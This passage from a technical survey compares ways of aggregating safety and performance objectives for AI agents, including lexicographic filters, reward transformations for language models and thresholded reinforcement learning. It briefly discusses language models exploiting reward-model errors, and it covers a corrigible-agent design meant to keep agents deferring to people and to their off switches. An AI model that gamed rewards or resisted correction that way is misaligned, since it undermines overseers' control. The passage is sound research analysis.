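The main test, BreakableBottles, takes place in a corridor of five squares. The agent must deliver two bottles. It can carry both at once, but then it risks dropping one and breaking it. One reward favours quick delivery and another penalises bottles on the floor. The experimenters also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that deducted 50 points for each bottle left behind. They compared their functions with a thresholded rule, which first brings the safety objective up to a set level and then maximises performance.

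SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded rule on this task. During the 5,000 practice episodes, some agents using the thresholded rule stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around 4,000. While still exploring, they reached situations where every way of finishing the task seemed too risky, so they stopped taking useful actions. SFELLA always gave performance some weight and did not stall in this way.

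SFELLA's advantage over the thresholded rule was mostly limited to the learning period. After training, the two rules did equally well on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, where the agent must move a box without trapping it in a corner, the thresholded rule did better overall. SFELLA was also less robust to changes of scale than the team had expected. When they rescaled the safety reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, it beat the thresholded rule in five of sixteen cases and lost in two. An exponential is very sensitive to units, so multiplying a loss of −1 by ten changes its transformed value from −1.7 to about −22,000.

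A further experiment showed the effect of the logarithm. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold, which it did not need. When gold rose to sixteen times its original value, the agent using SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for an earlier function with an upper limit. It gave up a little food and drink to do so. This trade is sensible for gold, but a designer may not want any gain in performance to make up for a safety loss.

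These agents learned tables of values for worlds with a few squares, so the results are weak evidence of how the same functions would work in a language model. Pihlakas has since extended the approach to goals with a target range, such as a comfortable temperature, where too much counts as a loss, as does too little. Researchers working on language models instead transformed the scores of reward models.

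### A sum that behaves like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the usual kind of reward model, in which the difference between two rewards gives the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. The team calls a response good on some property if people would prefer it to a reference response. If rᵢ is its reward on property i and rᵢ,ref is that of the reference, the probability that it is good is

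pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref))).

The transformed reward is the logarithm of this probability, and the total is the sum over all properties:

u = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgements on different properties are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property, such as both helpful and harmless. For single responses, u gives the same ranking as the geometric mean of the probabilities for each property. The overall probability cannot exceed the probability that the response is harmless, however helpful the response is.

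Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first has a probability of 0.9 on both properties, and the second has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so the responses score equally under ordinary addition. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed reward raises the balanced response's likelihood relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8, at a standard setting of the training method.

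The transformation also weakens the incentive to improve responses that are already good. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. This matters because a learned reward model can hardly measure such small differences reliably, and a language model may exploit the reward model's errors.

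The independence assumption only requires that judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness be independent for a given prompt and response, so the two may still conflict across responses. The assumption fails if people who find a particular response unhelpful also tend to find it harmful. When both probabilities are 0.5, the chance that a response is good on both counts is 0.25 if the judgements are independent and 0.5 if they always agree.

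The method replaces weights with reference points. A low reference makes a property easy to satisfy, so training soon concentrates on the others. In the main experiment, the team set the helpfulness reference at the estimated 75th percentile of the original model's responses, because a weighted sum had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness. The reference also corrects for the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change which responses are preferred, but it would change their logarithmic scores if the reference didn't move by the same amount.

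The team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They counted a response as a win if a separate reward model scored it above the original model's median on both properties. At the same distance from the original model, the transformed rewards won more often than the best of nine weighted sums and produced more balanced responses. The difference also appeared when the team generated up to 191 responses and picked the one with the highest combined score, so it did not depend on the training method.

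This measure of success favours a rule designed to satisfy both properties, although the team chose the weighted sum that performed best on it. The gain has two causes. When the trained model stayed close to the original, it had little opportunity to exploit the reward model, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the "and" effect. When the model moved further from the original, the weighted sums got worse because they exploited the reward model, and the gap grew. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, neither the logarithmic transformation nor the reference point improved training without the other.

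### Power means from a series of weighted sums

A geometric mean fixes the exponent at zero, but a developer may want a different one. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) train language models on any weighted power mean with an exponent of at most 1, which is the CES function with renamed parameters. With a weighted sum, a developer who has one model for each objective can combine their output probabilities without further training. No such shortcut exists for other exponents, and training directly on the power mean has to be repeated whenever the exponent or the weights change.

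Xiong and Singh avoid this by setting a target, namely all combinations of average rewards whose power mean reaches a chosen level. Their practical method then repeats four steps:

1. Combine the single-objective models using the current weights, which are equal at first.
2. Estimate the combined model's average reward on each objective.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set, and set new weights in proportion to the remaining gaps.
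4. Average these weights with those from earlier rounds.

Suppose the target is a reward of at least 0.5 on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and the current model reaches 0.1 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, so the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Each round uses only a weighted sum, but the weights shift towards the objective furthest below its target.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no weighted sum selects B, because a language model chooses probabilities over responses and the rewards here are averages. Randomizing between responses fills the gap in which B lies, so each undominated combination of average rewards can be reached with some set of weights. The power mean in effect determines which weights to use, so it limits trade-offs only between averages. A model that is very safe on most prompts and dangerous on a few could still reach the target. OpenAI's product, by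 contrast, applies to each response.

In their experiments, Xiong and Singh ran seven rounds on Llama 2 7B, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The table shows the distance from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness at an exponent of 0.5. The two linear methods combine separately trained models by averaging either their parameters or their output probabilities.

| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Series of weighted sums | Averaged parameters | Averaged probabilities | Direct training on the power mean |
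|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.555 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 1.314 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.153 | 1.137 | 1.526 |

The new method came closest to the target in nine of ten comparisons, including those for harmlessness and humour, partly because it minimises the distance to the target while the linear methods optimise a different objective. Direct training did worst in nine of the ten. A power mean with this exponent is undefined for negative rewards, so direct training replaced them with zero. Xiong and Singh suspect that this removed the training signal where the model was doing badly.

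The results were mixed when only the lowest reward counted. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method had a minimum reward of 0.034, compared with −0.135 for an existing method for this purpose. For harmlessness and humour, the existing method had the higher minimum, at 1.146 against 1.097.

All of these methods require someone to choose the exponent and the weights. Xiong and Singh propose estimating the weights from how often people single out each objective when they compare two responses. Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* describes another option, a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. People can then compare the policies' behavior and choose one without first settling on an exponent.

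## Lexicographic order and sequential filtering

A lexicographic order requires only a ranking of the criteria by importance, without weights or an exponent. The agent compares actions on the first criterion and uses the next one only to break an exact tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. In the running example, an agent that puts safety first chooses A, and one that puts performance first chooses C. Neither agent chooses B, because it isn't the best action on either criterion.

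*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* defines lexicographic order for any number of criteria. Applied to losses, this order prefers the action with the lower loss on the first criterion where the two actions differ. Even the smallest advantage on the first criterion therefore outweighs any number of disadvantages on later ones.

### Why no single number represents the order

Weighted sums and CES functions turn a list of losses into one number. Debreu showed in 1954 that no such function can represent a lexicographic order when the criteria vary continuously. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) starts from this result.

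To prove this, suppose a function U gave every pair of losses a number, with higher numbers for better pairs. For any safety loss x, the pairs (x, 0) and (x, 1) tie on safety, and the first has the lower performance loss. U(x, 0) must therefore be higher than U(x, 1), with a gap between them. If y is a larger safety loss, even (x, 1) ranks ahead of (y, 0), so the whole gap for x lies above the whole gap for y.

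Every safety loss between 0 and 1 thus has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction. An endless list can contain every fraction, but no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. There are therefore more gaps than fractions, so U cannot exist.

The result rules out curved and discontinuous functions as well as weighted sums. It does not make the order irrational or even complicated. Mandler proves that consulting consistent criteria in sequence always gives a consistent ranking, and notes that *n* ordinary functions, one for each criterion, are enough to describe it. Rizza, of the University of East Anglia, discusses another way out, which is to use values outside the real numbers, some of them infinitely small compared with others. (Hausner's theorem, also from 1954, extends lexicographic comparison to lotteries.)

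The theorem matters less for an artificial agent than it might seem, because a computer stores each loss with a limited number of digits. Only finitely many pairs of losses are therefore possible, and a designer can always number them from worst to best. A weighted sum can produce this numbering if one weight is sufficiently larger than the other.

### How large the weight gap must be

Suppose the safety loss comes in steps of 0.01. The smallest possible difference in safety then adds 0.01w₁ to the weighted sum, and the largest possible difference in performance adds w₂. Safety has strict priority if 0.01w₁ is larger than w₂, so w₁/w₂ must be above 100. At exactly 100, the (safety, performance) loss pairs (0.05, 1) and (0.06, 0) tie, although the first is safer.

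A much smaller ratio may be enough on a particular menu. Among A, B and C, for example, any ratio above about 1.13 selects A. But only a ratio above 100 guarantees strict priority on every menu the agent might face.

When criteria are measured in steps of 0.01, each further criterion multiplies the largest weight by about 100, because one step on a criterion has to outweigh all later criteria combined. Weights of 10,201, 101 and 1 are sufficient for three criteria, but with five the largest weight is about 104 million. Finer measurement also requires larger weights. If the first of two losses has ten decimal places, its weight must be more than ten billion times the second, and a standard floating-point number then has only about six decimal places left for the second loss.

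Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weight gaps to design a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In the basic version, the agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve, or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

- U₁, deference, is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it does not.
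- U₂, access to the off switch, falls below 0 if the agent changes the chance that the switch works.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, low impact, runs from 0 down to −1 as the agent changes what it could later achieve.
- U₅, usefulness for the task, lies between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in this order and must also satisfy three conditions:

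α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅.

The first condition requires the loss from not waiting to exceed the most the agent could gain by it. Failing to wait lowers the sum by 2α₁, and the agent could gain at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2Bα₅ on the task. Halving both sides of this inequality gives the condition. The third condition works only if |c_min| is the smallest non-zero impact penalty. If B is 1 and |c_min| is 0.01, the weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The top weights can be close together because deference and truthfulness switch between −1 and 1, with no small violations.

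The first condition leaves out α₂, which is harmless in the single-round game only because U₂ is always zero there. Nayebi counts every state that follows from waiting and being switched off as a shutdown state, so the switch works by definition. If the switch could break, a designer would have to add ½α₂ to the right-hand side.

The jumps may also disappear in practice. Nayebi suggests measuring deference in a language model by the log-probability of a stop token, and impact by distances between the model's internal states. Both vary continuously, so a gain on the task could again outweigh a small enough loss of deference.

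Another theorem allows for errors in the learned utilities and bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound rises in proportion to the error in the weighted sum and falls as the margins in the three conditions grow. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not lower the bound, because it enlarges the errors as much as the margins. If |c_min| is 0.01 and each utility can be wrong by about 0.0006 or more, the bound exceeds 1 for any choice of weights and so guarantees nothing.

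The proof for several rounds is more restrictive still. It requires each margin to exceed

2B_max γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next round's utility relative to this round's, and B_max is the most that one round can contribute. The margin for impact is always below α₄, while B_max is always above 4α₄. The condition therefore fails unless γ is below 1/9, and with |c_min| at 0.01 it fails unless γ is below about 0.00125. An agent with such a discount factor hardly plans ahead at all. Nayebi suggests that future designs could enlarge the gaps as γ approaches 1, but larger gaps also raise B_max, so the limit of 1/9 applies to any weights.

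Another way to find a weight is to take it from an agent that already follows the priority order. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a simulated car with a lexicographic method that adjusts the weight on safety during learning. The weight settled at about 5.7, compared with 1 for the driving task. They then fixed this weight and trained a new agent on the weighted sum.

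| | Lexicographic training | Fixed weight of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a crash | 98.7% | 100% |
| Episodes in which the car reached its goal | 98.7% | 0% |
| Average speed | 20.8 km/h | 7.5 km/h |

The new agent drove far below the minimum speed of 20 km/h and ran out of time. It earned safety reward at every step for keeping to its lane, which outweighed the penalty for driving slowly.

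The weight was probably not the cause. Judging by the paper's averages, the first agent earned roughly 0.3 points of safety reward per step and the slow one roughly 0.1. The first agent also did better on the task, so its behaviour would have scored higher on the weighted sum too. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues think the slow agent got stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves. Even when a weight gap makes the right behaviour optimal, training may fail to find it.

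### Why strict order seldom reaches the second criterion

Measured losses almost never tie exactly, so an agent with a strict order seldom uses its second criterion. Suppose the agent could also choose an action with a safety loss of 0.051 and a performance loss of 0.02. This action would be almost as safe as A and as fast as C, but a strict safety-first agent would still choose A, accepting 0.68 more performance loss to reduce the safety loss by 0.001. If the safety losses are estimates, that difference may just be measurement error.

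Rounding the safety losses helps only a little. If ten actions have random safety losses in steps of 0.01, two or more share the lowest value about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, performance has no influence on the choice.

Exact ties are more common when the first criterion takes few values. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates strict order with a small map on which leaving certain squares carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting square, the agent goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward. Shakerinava et al. consider lexicographic objectives appropriate only where people cannot trade one objective for another, and they accept that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

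Slack is the amount by which an action may fall short of the best on a criterion and still remain eligible. It makes the second criterion affect the choice more often. With a slack of 0.01 on safety, the agent above would treat A and the faster action as equally safe and choose the faster one.

### Heitzig's filter

Heitzig's alternative to CES aggregation is a sequence of filters with slack. The slack on each criterion is a share of the range of losses on the menu, and he suggests 10 per cent. The agent proceeds as follows:

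1. It finds the lowest and highest values of the first loss, L₁, on the menu.
2. It sets a threshold at the lowest value plus 10 per cent of the difference between the two, and discards every action above the threshold.
3. It filters the surviving actions by L₂ in the same way, and continues through the list of criteria.
4. It uses the last loss to guide the choice among the actions that remain.

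Heitzig would make the final choice partly at random, but in the examples here the final choice is the action with the lowest value of the last loss. He also doesn't specify whether the range for L₂ covers the whole menu or only the actions that passed the earlier filter. If it covers only those actions, later filters are usually stricter, because a smaller set of actions tends to have a smaller range.

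In the running example, safety losses run from 0.05 to 0.65. If the agent filters by safety first with a slack of 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.11, which only A meets. If it filters by performance first with the same slack, the losses run from 0.02 to 0.70, the threshold is 0.088, and only C remains. The order of the criteria therefore decides the outcome at this slack, as it does under strict lexicographic order.

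More slack changes this.

| Slack, as a share of the range | Choice with safety first | Choice with performance first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49% | A | C |
| 50 or 51% | A | B |
| 52 to 99% | B | B |
| 100% | C | A |

At 100 per cent, the first filter removes nothing, so the second criterion alone decides. The slack therefore matters as much as the order, and a designer who ranks safety first may still give it very little influence.

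Within the slack, performance takes priority over safety, the reverse of the stated order. Suppose the menu also held an action with losses of (0.11, 0.699). It would just pass the safety filter, and the agent would prefer it to A, although it more than doubles the safety loss to reduce the performance loss by 0.001. The slack is therefore the extra safety loss the agent may accept for any gain in performance, however small.

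The order matters even more when there are many criteria. If thirty actions have random, independent losses, a filter with 10 per cent slack leaves about four on average, and a second filter applied to those leaves little more than one, so the third criterion has almost no effect on the choice. In the comparison of energy technologies mentioned earlier, nearly all of the 40 or so criteria would be irrelevant. Applying every filter to the whole menu at once would not help. As Wierzbicki and colleagues observe, with that many criteria almost every option has the worst value on at least one, so such filters would probably discard everything.

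Mandler shows that yes-or-no tests give the same ranking in any order if they all set different cutoffs on the same underlying ranking, as "safety loss at most 0.1" and "safety loss at most 0.3" do. This generally isn't guaranteed for tests of different things, such as side effects and delay.

### How a bad option loosens the filter

Because Heitzig's slack depends on the range of safety losses on the menu, adding a dangerous action can make the agent less cautious. Suppose three actions have safety losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The threshold is 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.12, so only the safest action passes. Adding an action with a safety loss of 0.90 raises the threshold to 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.18. The action at 0.15 now passes too, and the agent will take it if it is faster than the action at 0.10, even though neither action has changed.

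Min–max scaling has the same weakness, but the filter limits the damage. Losses never exceed 1, so adding a bad option can never raise the slack above 0.1. In this example, the threshold therefore cannot rise above 0.19, and the action at 0.30 stays excluded however bad the added options are. Under a weighted sum of min–max scaled losses, adding one useless option was enough to make C the chosen action, even though its safety loss is 0.65.

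Like min–max scaling, the filter can magnify trivial differences. If the safety losses range only from 0.001 to 0.002, the slack is 0.0001, and the agent may accept a long delay to avoid a negligible risk. If every action is dangerous, the filter still lets the least dangerous one through, because the threshold is the lowest loss plus the slack. A designer who wants the agent to stop and ask for help in such cases has to add a separate rule.

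### How fixed slack can lead to cycles

A fixed slack does not depend on the worst action, but it causes a different problem if the agent compares actions in pairs. Suppose the agent treats two actions as equally safe when their safety losses differ by at most 0.1, and then chooses the faster. Otherwise it chooses the safer. Consider three actions:

| Action | Safety loss | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
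| X | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.26 | 0.10 |

X and Y differ by 0.08 in safety, which is within the slack, so the agent prefers Y because it is faster. Y and Z also differ by 0.08, so the agent prefers Z, which is faster still. But X is safer than Z by 0.16, which is more than the slack, so the agent prefers X to Z. These preferences form a cycle, so no action is best. The psychologist Amos Tversky made this kind of intransitivity well known in 1969.

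The outcome then depends on the order of the comparisons, so whoever chooses the order can obtain any of the three options. If the agent first compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, it ends up with Z. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

Slack can also let safety get much worse over repeated replacements, because it limits each increase in safety loss but not the total. Suppose a developer replaces an agent's current plan whenever a faster one has a safety loss at most 0.1 higher. Ten replacements that each add 0.08 would all be allowed, but together they would raise the safety loss by 0.8.

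### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to avoid the cycle is to filter the whole menu at once, so that the agent compares every action with the same minimum. With a fixed slack of 0.1, the threshold for X, Y and Z is 0.20. X and Y pass, Z does not, and the agent chooses Y.

But the choice still depends on the menu. If X becomes unavailable, the lowest safety loss is 0.18 and the threshold rises to 0.28. Z now passes, and the agent switches from Y to the less safe Z, even though it had not chosen X. Filtering the whole menu also does not prevent a gradual decline in safety if each new menu contains only the current plan and a slightly less safe one.

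An absolute threshold removes both problems. The designer fixes a level in advance, such as 0.20, and the first criterion is then a yes-or-no test of whether the safety loss is at or below it. Mandler's theorem covers such tests, so the resulting ranking has no cycles. Adding or removing other actions cannot change how the agent ranks two given actions. Here the agent ranks Y first, X second and Z third.

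To set an absolute threshold, the designer has to understand the scale well enough to justify 0.20 rather than 0.15, which is harder for a general measure of side effects than for a probability of collision. A threshold of 0.20 also rejects an action at 0.201 but accepts one at 0.199, without distinguishing the latter from an action at 0.

A more serious problem arises when every action fails the test, because they all tie on the first criterion and performance decides. With a threshold of 0.04 in the running example, A, B and C all fail, and the agent takes C, the least safe of them. To prevent this, the designer can replace the test with the amount by which the safety loss exceeds the threshold, counting anything below the threshold as zero. The excesses are then 0.01, 0.32 and 0.61, and the agent takes A. This rule also gives a consistent ranking, but above the threshold it is a strict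 order again, so performance only breaks exact ties in safety loss.

Designers can instead round the safety loss into bands, such as 0.10 to just under 0.20, and treat actions in the same band as equally safe. This also gives a consistent ranking, and it makes ties in safety common over the whole scale. A weighted sum can then reproduce the order with a smaller weight ratio, above 10 for steps of 0.1 instead of above 100 for steps of 0.01. The drawback is that tiny differences in safety loss affect the ranking at the edge of every band. Actions at 0.199 and 0.201 fall into different bands, even though actions at 0.101 and 0.199 share one.

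The next table compares the choices under these rules. The added disaster has losses of 1 on both criteria.

| Rule | X, Y, Z | Y, Z | X, Y, Z and a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, slack of 0.1 | Depends on the order | Z | Depends on the order |
| Whole menu, slack of 0.1 | Y | Z | Y |
| Whole menu, slack of 10% of the range | X | Y | Y |
| Absolute threshold of 0.20 | Y | Y | Y |
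| Bands 0.1 wide | Y | Y | Y |

When an agent faces many different menus and the safety loss has a clear meaning, an absolute threshold or fixed bands are better than a slack relative to the menu. A relative slack is easier to set up because it doesn't require judging how much harm is acceptable, but making that judgement is often the purpose of the safety criterion.

### Constraints, penalties and target sets

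Filtering resembles several other methods that give safety special treatment. An appendix to the paper by Shakerinava and colleagues compares three of them, with R for the risk of a policy and C for its cost:

- A constraint minimises C among the policies whose risk is at most δ.
- A penalty minimises C + λR, which is a weighted sum.
- Lexicographic optimisation minimises R and then minimises C among the policies with the lowest R.

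The appendix illustrates them with an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of a danger zone. Cost is the length of the path, and risk is the share of the path inside the zone. The lexicographic path goes round the zone. The penalty leads to a shorter path that cuts through it. A constraint can produce either path, depending on δ. If δ is zero, the path goes round the zone.

The picture slightly understates what penalties can do, because it shows the result for only one λ. On any finite menu, a large enough λ selects the lexicographic choice, but on a continuous trade-off there may be no such λ. Suppose the lowest cost available at risk R is C = 1 − √R. This curve is infinitely steep near zero risk, so for any finite λ, the first small amount of risk lowers C by far more than it raises the penalty. The penalised optimum is R = 1/(4λ²), which is 0.25 for λ = 1 and 0.0025 for λ =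 10, but it never reaches the lexicographic optimum of R = 0, where C = 1.

A filter with slack is a constraint whose limit δ depends on the menu. With no slack it becomes lexicographic optimisation, and with a limit fixed in advance it becomes an ordinary constraint. The methods differ most when no option on the menu is safe, as the last column shows for the running example.

| Method | Setting | Choice | If no action is safe enough |
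|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | λ = 1 | C | Still trades safety for performance |
| Constraint | L₁ at most 0.40 | B | Has no solution |
| Lexicographic order | Safety first | A | Takes the safest action |
| Filter | Safety first, 10% slack | A | Takes an action close to the safest |

A constraint with no solution may be an advantage if the agent then stops and asks for instructions. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that thresholds give the designer more flexibility when some harm is tolerable, but require more complex algorithms and prior knowledge of the range of costs. They describe lexicographic methods as stricter and usually needing less computation.

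Constraints on averages also give the agent a reason to randomise. If the limit of 0.40 applies to the expected safety loss, the agent can choose C with probability 0.583 and A otherwise. This meets the limit exactly and has an expected performance loss of 0.303, lower than B's 0.36, but the agent takes an action with a safety loss of 0.65 more than half of the time. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy under such constraints may have to randomise, whereas under a lexicographic order at least one best policy is deterministic. A designer who wants to limit the harm of each action has to constrain each action's safety loss rather than the average.

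The target sets of Dima and colleagues, described earlier, differ from all of these methods because no criterion comes first and the agent has no reason to prefer one point in the set to another. The shape of the set, which must be convex, determines which trade-offs are possible. If the designer caps the probability of each of several bad outcomes separately, the set is a box, and a low probability of one outcome cannot make up for a high probability of another. In the team's fruit-buying example, apples can replace oranges one for one, but no number of apples justifies exceeding the ten-euro limit.

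Like a constraint, a target set can be impossible to reach, and it also restricts averages rather than single outcomes. If the designer of the running example required both expected losses to be at most 0.40, B would qualify, but so would any lottery that chose C with a probability between about 0.44 and 0.58 and A otherwise. Heitzig's filter can then help choose among the actions the target still allows.

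## Priority rules in reinforcement learning and in human driving

The filters described so far compare losses that the agent already knows. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to estimate them, and each action also affects what it can do later. The agent usually estimates Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes the action now and chooses well afterwards. To follow a priority rule, the agent can learn separate Q-values for each criterion and use them to filter its actions in order of priority.

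### Filtering by learned values

Zoltán Gábor and colleagues proposed a priority rule in 1998. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how the agent lowers every Q-value above a threshold to that threshold. All actions that reach the threshold then tie, and the next criterion decides between them.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added proofs that methods of this kind converge. Their value-based method filters actions by their Q-values, one criterion at a time, with the same slack τ for every criterion. It learns a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and τ is smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values, which isn't known in advance. Taken literally, this condition also rules out exact ties, but a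 strict order uses the second criterion only when actions tie on the first. The condition therefore presumably refers to the smallest non-zero gap.

For a larger τ, they prove only that the total shortfall on each of the first two criteria is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.01 at each step can add up to a shortfall of 1.

Their other method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while penalizing any loss on the first. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the weights change during training to protect the one with higher priority.

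Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with three methods for constrained learning. On a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart, their algorithms all learned fairly safe behaviour, and one earned the most reward of any safe method. On a grid with unsafe squares, that algorithm was the safest but never earned any reward, while their other two combined reasonable safety with the highest rewards.

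At a simulated intersection with dense traffic, every method had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, yet the cars learned to reach their destination more often. The team calls this failing gracefully, because the agent pursues the second objective when the first is too difficult. When the first objective is safety, this is a serious fault. It resembles the earlier case in which every action fails an absolute threshold and the choice depends on performance. A designer would probably prefer a car that stops when it cannot learn to avoid collisions.

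### How a filter can miss the goal

Slack causes a further problem when the agent uses it at every step. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) show this in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* with a small maze that has a bad tile between the start and the goal. The agent can cross the tile and arrive in two steps, or go around it in four. Its first criterion is reaching the goal and its second is avoiding bad tiles, so an agent with some slack should take the detour.

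Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. At the start, the direct route has a Q-value of 0.9 and the detour has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the slack must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour. At the last square before the goal, stepping into the goal has a Q-value of 1. Bumping into the wall and staying put has a Q-value of 0.9, because the agent could still reach the goal on the next step. The slack must be below 0.1 to rule out this wasted step, so no slack value meets both conditions.

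Each action's Q-value is calculated as if the agent will follow the best policy for the first criterion from then on, so the Q-value for bumping into the wall is based on going straight to the goal afterward. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same slack, and bumping into the wall passes the filter again. The second criterion doesn't help, since neither move touches a bad tile. Each wasted step looks almost optimal, but an agent that keeps wasting steps never reaches the goal.

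The two conditions are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, whereas designers usually set it close to 1. An absolute threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the threshold is 1, only the final step reaches it, so the first criterion determines the action everywhere else and the agent walks over the bad tile. A threshold low enough to allow the detour also allows bumping into the wall.

The failure is consistent with the proofs by Skalse and colleagues, which show convergence to the best policy only when the slack is very small. Their weaker guarantee limits the shortfall to the slack divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a slack of 0.1 is just enough to permit the wasted step, and the limit is then 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the entire value of the goal.

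A longer maze shows that a uniform slack can also fail when the agent does reach the goal. Four rows contain bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. One reasonable policy is to avoid only the worse tiles. But with discounting, a detour near the goal lowers the value of reaching it by more than the same detour farther away. With γ = 0.9, a detour around the last row lowers this value by 0.171, while one around the milder row before it lowers it by 0.139. Any slack that allows the agent to avoid the last row, which has the higher penalty, therefore also allows it to avoid the milder one. An absolute threshold fails too, because a threshold low enough to permit the first detour permits all the later ones.

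In 2011, Peter Vamplew and colleagues had found that thresholded learning also failed when the first criterion produced rewards or costs during the task, because the agent ignored those it had already received. This matters for safety because many side effects accumulate during a task. If a robot is allowed to cause up to ten units of damage and has already caused nine, a rule that looks only at future damage could let it cause ten more.

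Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method by estimating the value of what the agent would actually do next, but its policy then kept oscillating. They had more success with an alternative that doesn't use Q-values. It adjusts the policy to improve the most important objective still below its threshold, while avoiding changes that would worsen more important ones. In a maze where reaching the goal took priority over avoiding bad tiles, four of ten training runs produced policies that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. When avoiding bad tiles took priority over speed, seven of ten did. The alternative can solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but not reliably.

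### Forbidding actions outright

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, train the tasks in order of priority and forbid any action that is too bad for a more important one. With two tasks, the combined value of an action is

Q = ln c₁ + Q₂,

where c₁ is 1 if the action's value on the first task lies within the slack and 0 if it does not. A permitted action adds ln 1 = 0, so the second task alone decides. For a forbidden action, ln c₁ is minus infinity, and no performance can make up for it.

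The team tested the method on an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They first trained the agent on the two tasks separately and combined the results without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U because its values for reaching the goal were calculated as if it could drive through the walls. After further training with the forbidden actions excluded, it learned to drive out of the U and around it.

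Of the methods compared, only this one kept collisions at zero while learning the second task. One of the alternatives was the same method with an extra penalty in place of the ban, so the comparison is more informative than one between unrelated algorithms. Some of the others reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle.

The filter bans actions based on the agent's learned values, so it lets a dangerous action through if the agent underestimates the danger. Designers also have to choose the slack by hand, on the scale of those values, and Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount may be hard to judge.

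### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies priorities to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded behaviour. This avoids dangerous experiments during training, but the agent cannot test an action that the recordings don't cover. LexiSafe therefore keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

With one safety cost, training has two phases, which can alternate or run one after the other:

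1. In the safety phase, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to lower costs than usual for the situation.
2. In the reward phase, the same policy gives each recorded action a weight of exp(βAʳ − λAᶜ). Here Aʳ and Aᶜ measure how far the action's expected reward and cost exceed what is usual in that situation, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The penalty λ rises while the estimated cost exceeds a fixed limit and falls, but never below zero, while it is under the limit.

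With several safety costs, each gets its own phase in order of priority before the reward phase.

LexiSafe's reward phase uses a weighted sum with an adjustable weight. The method also does not follow a strict lexicographic order, because it accepts any cost below the limit. It is closer to a constraint with an absolute threshold.

Yang and colleagues tested the single-cost version on twelve simulated tasks, such as making robots run or circle within safety limits. They trained it five times per task and recorded 250 trial runs. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the limit, and the averages weight each task equally.

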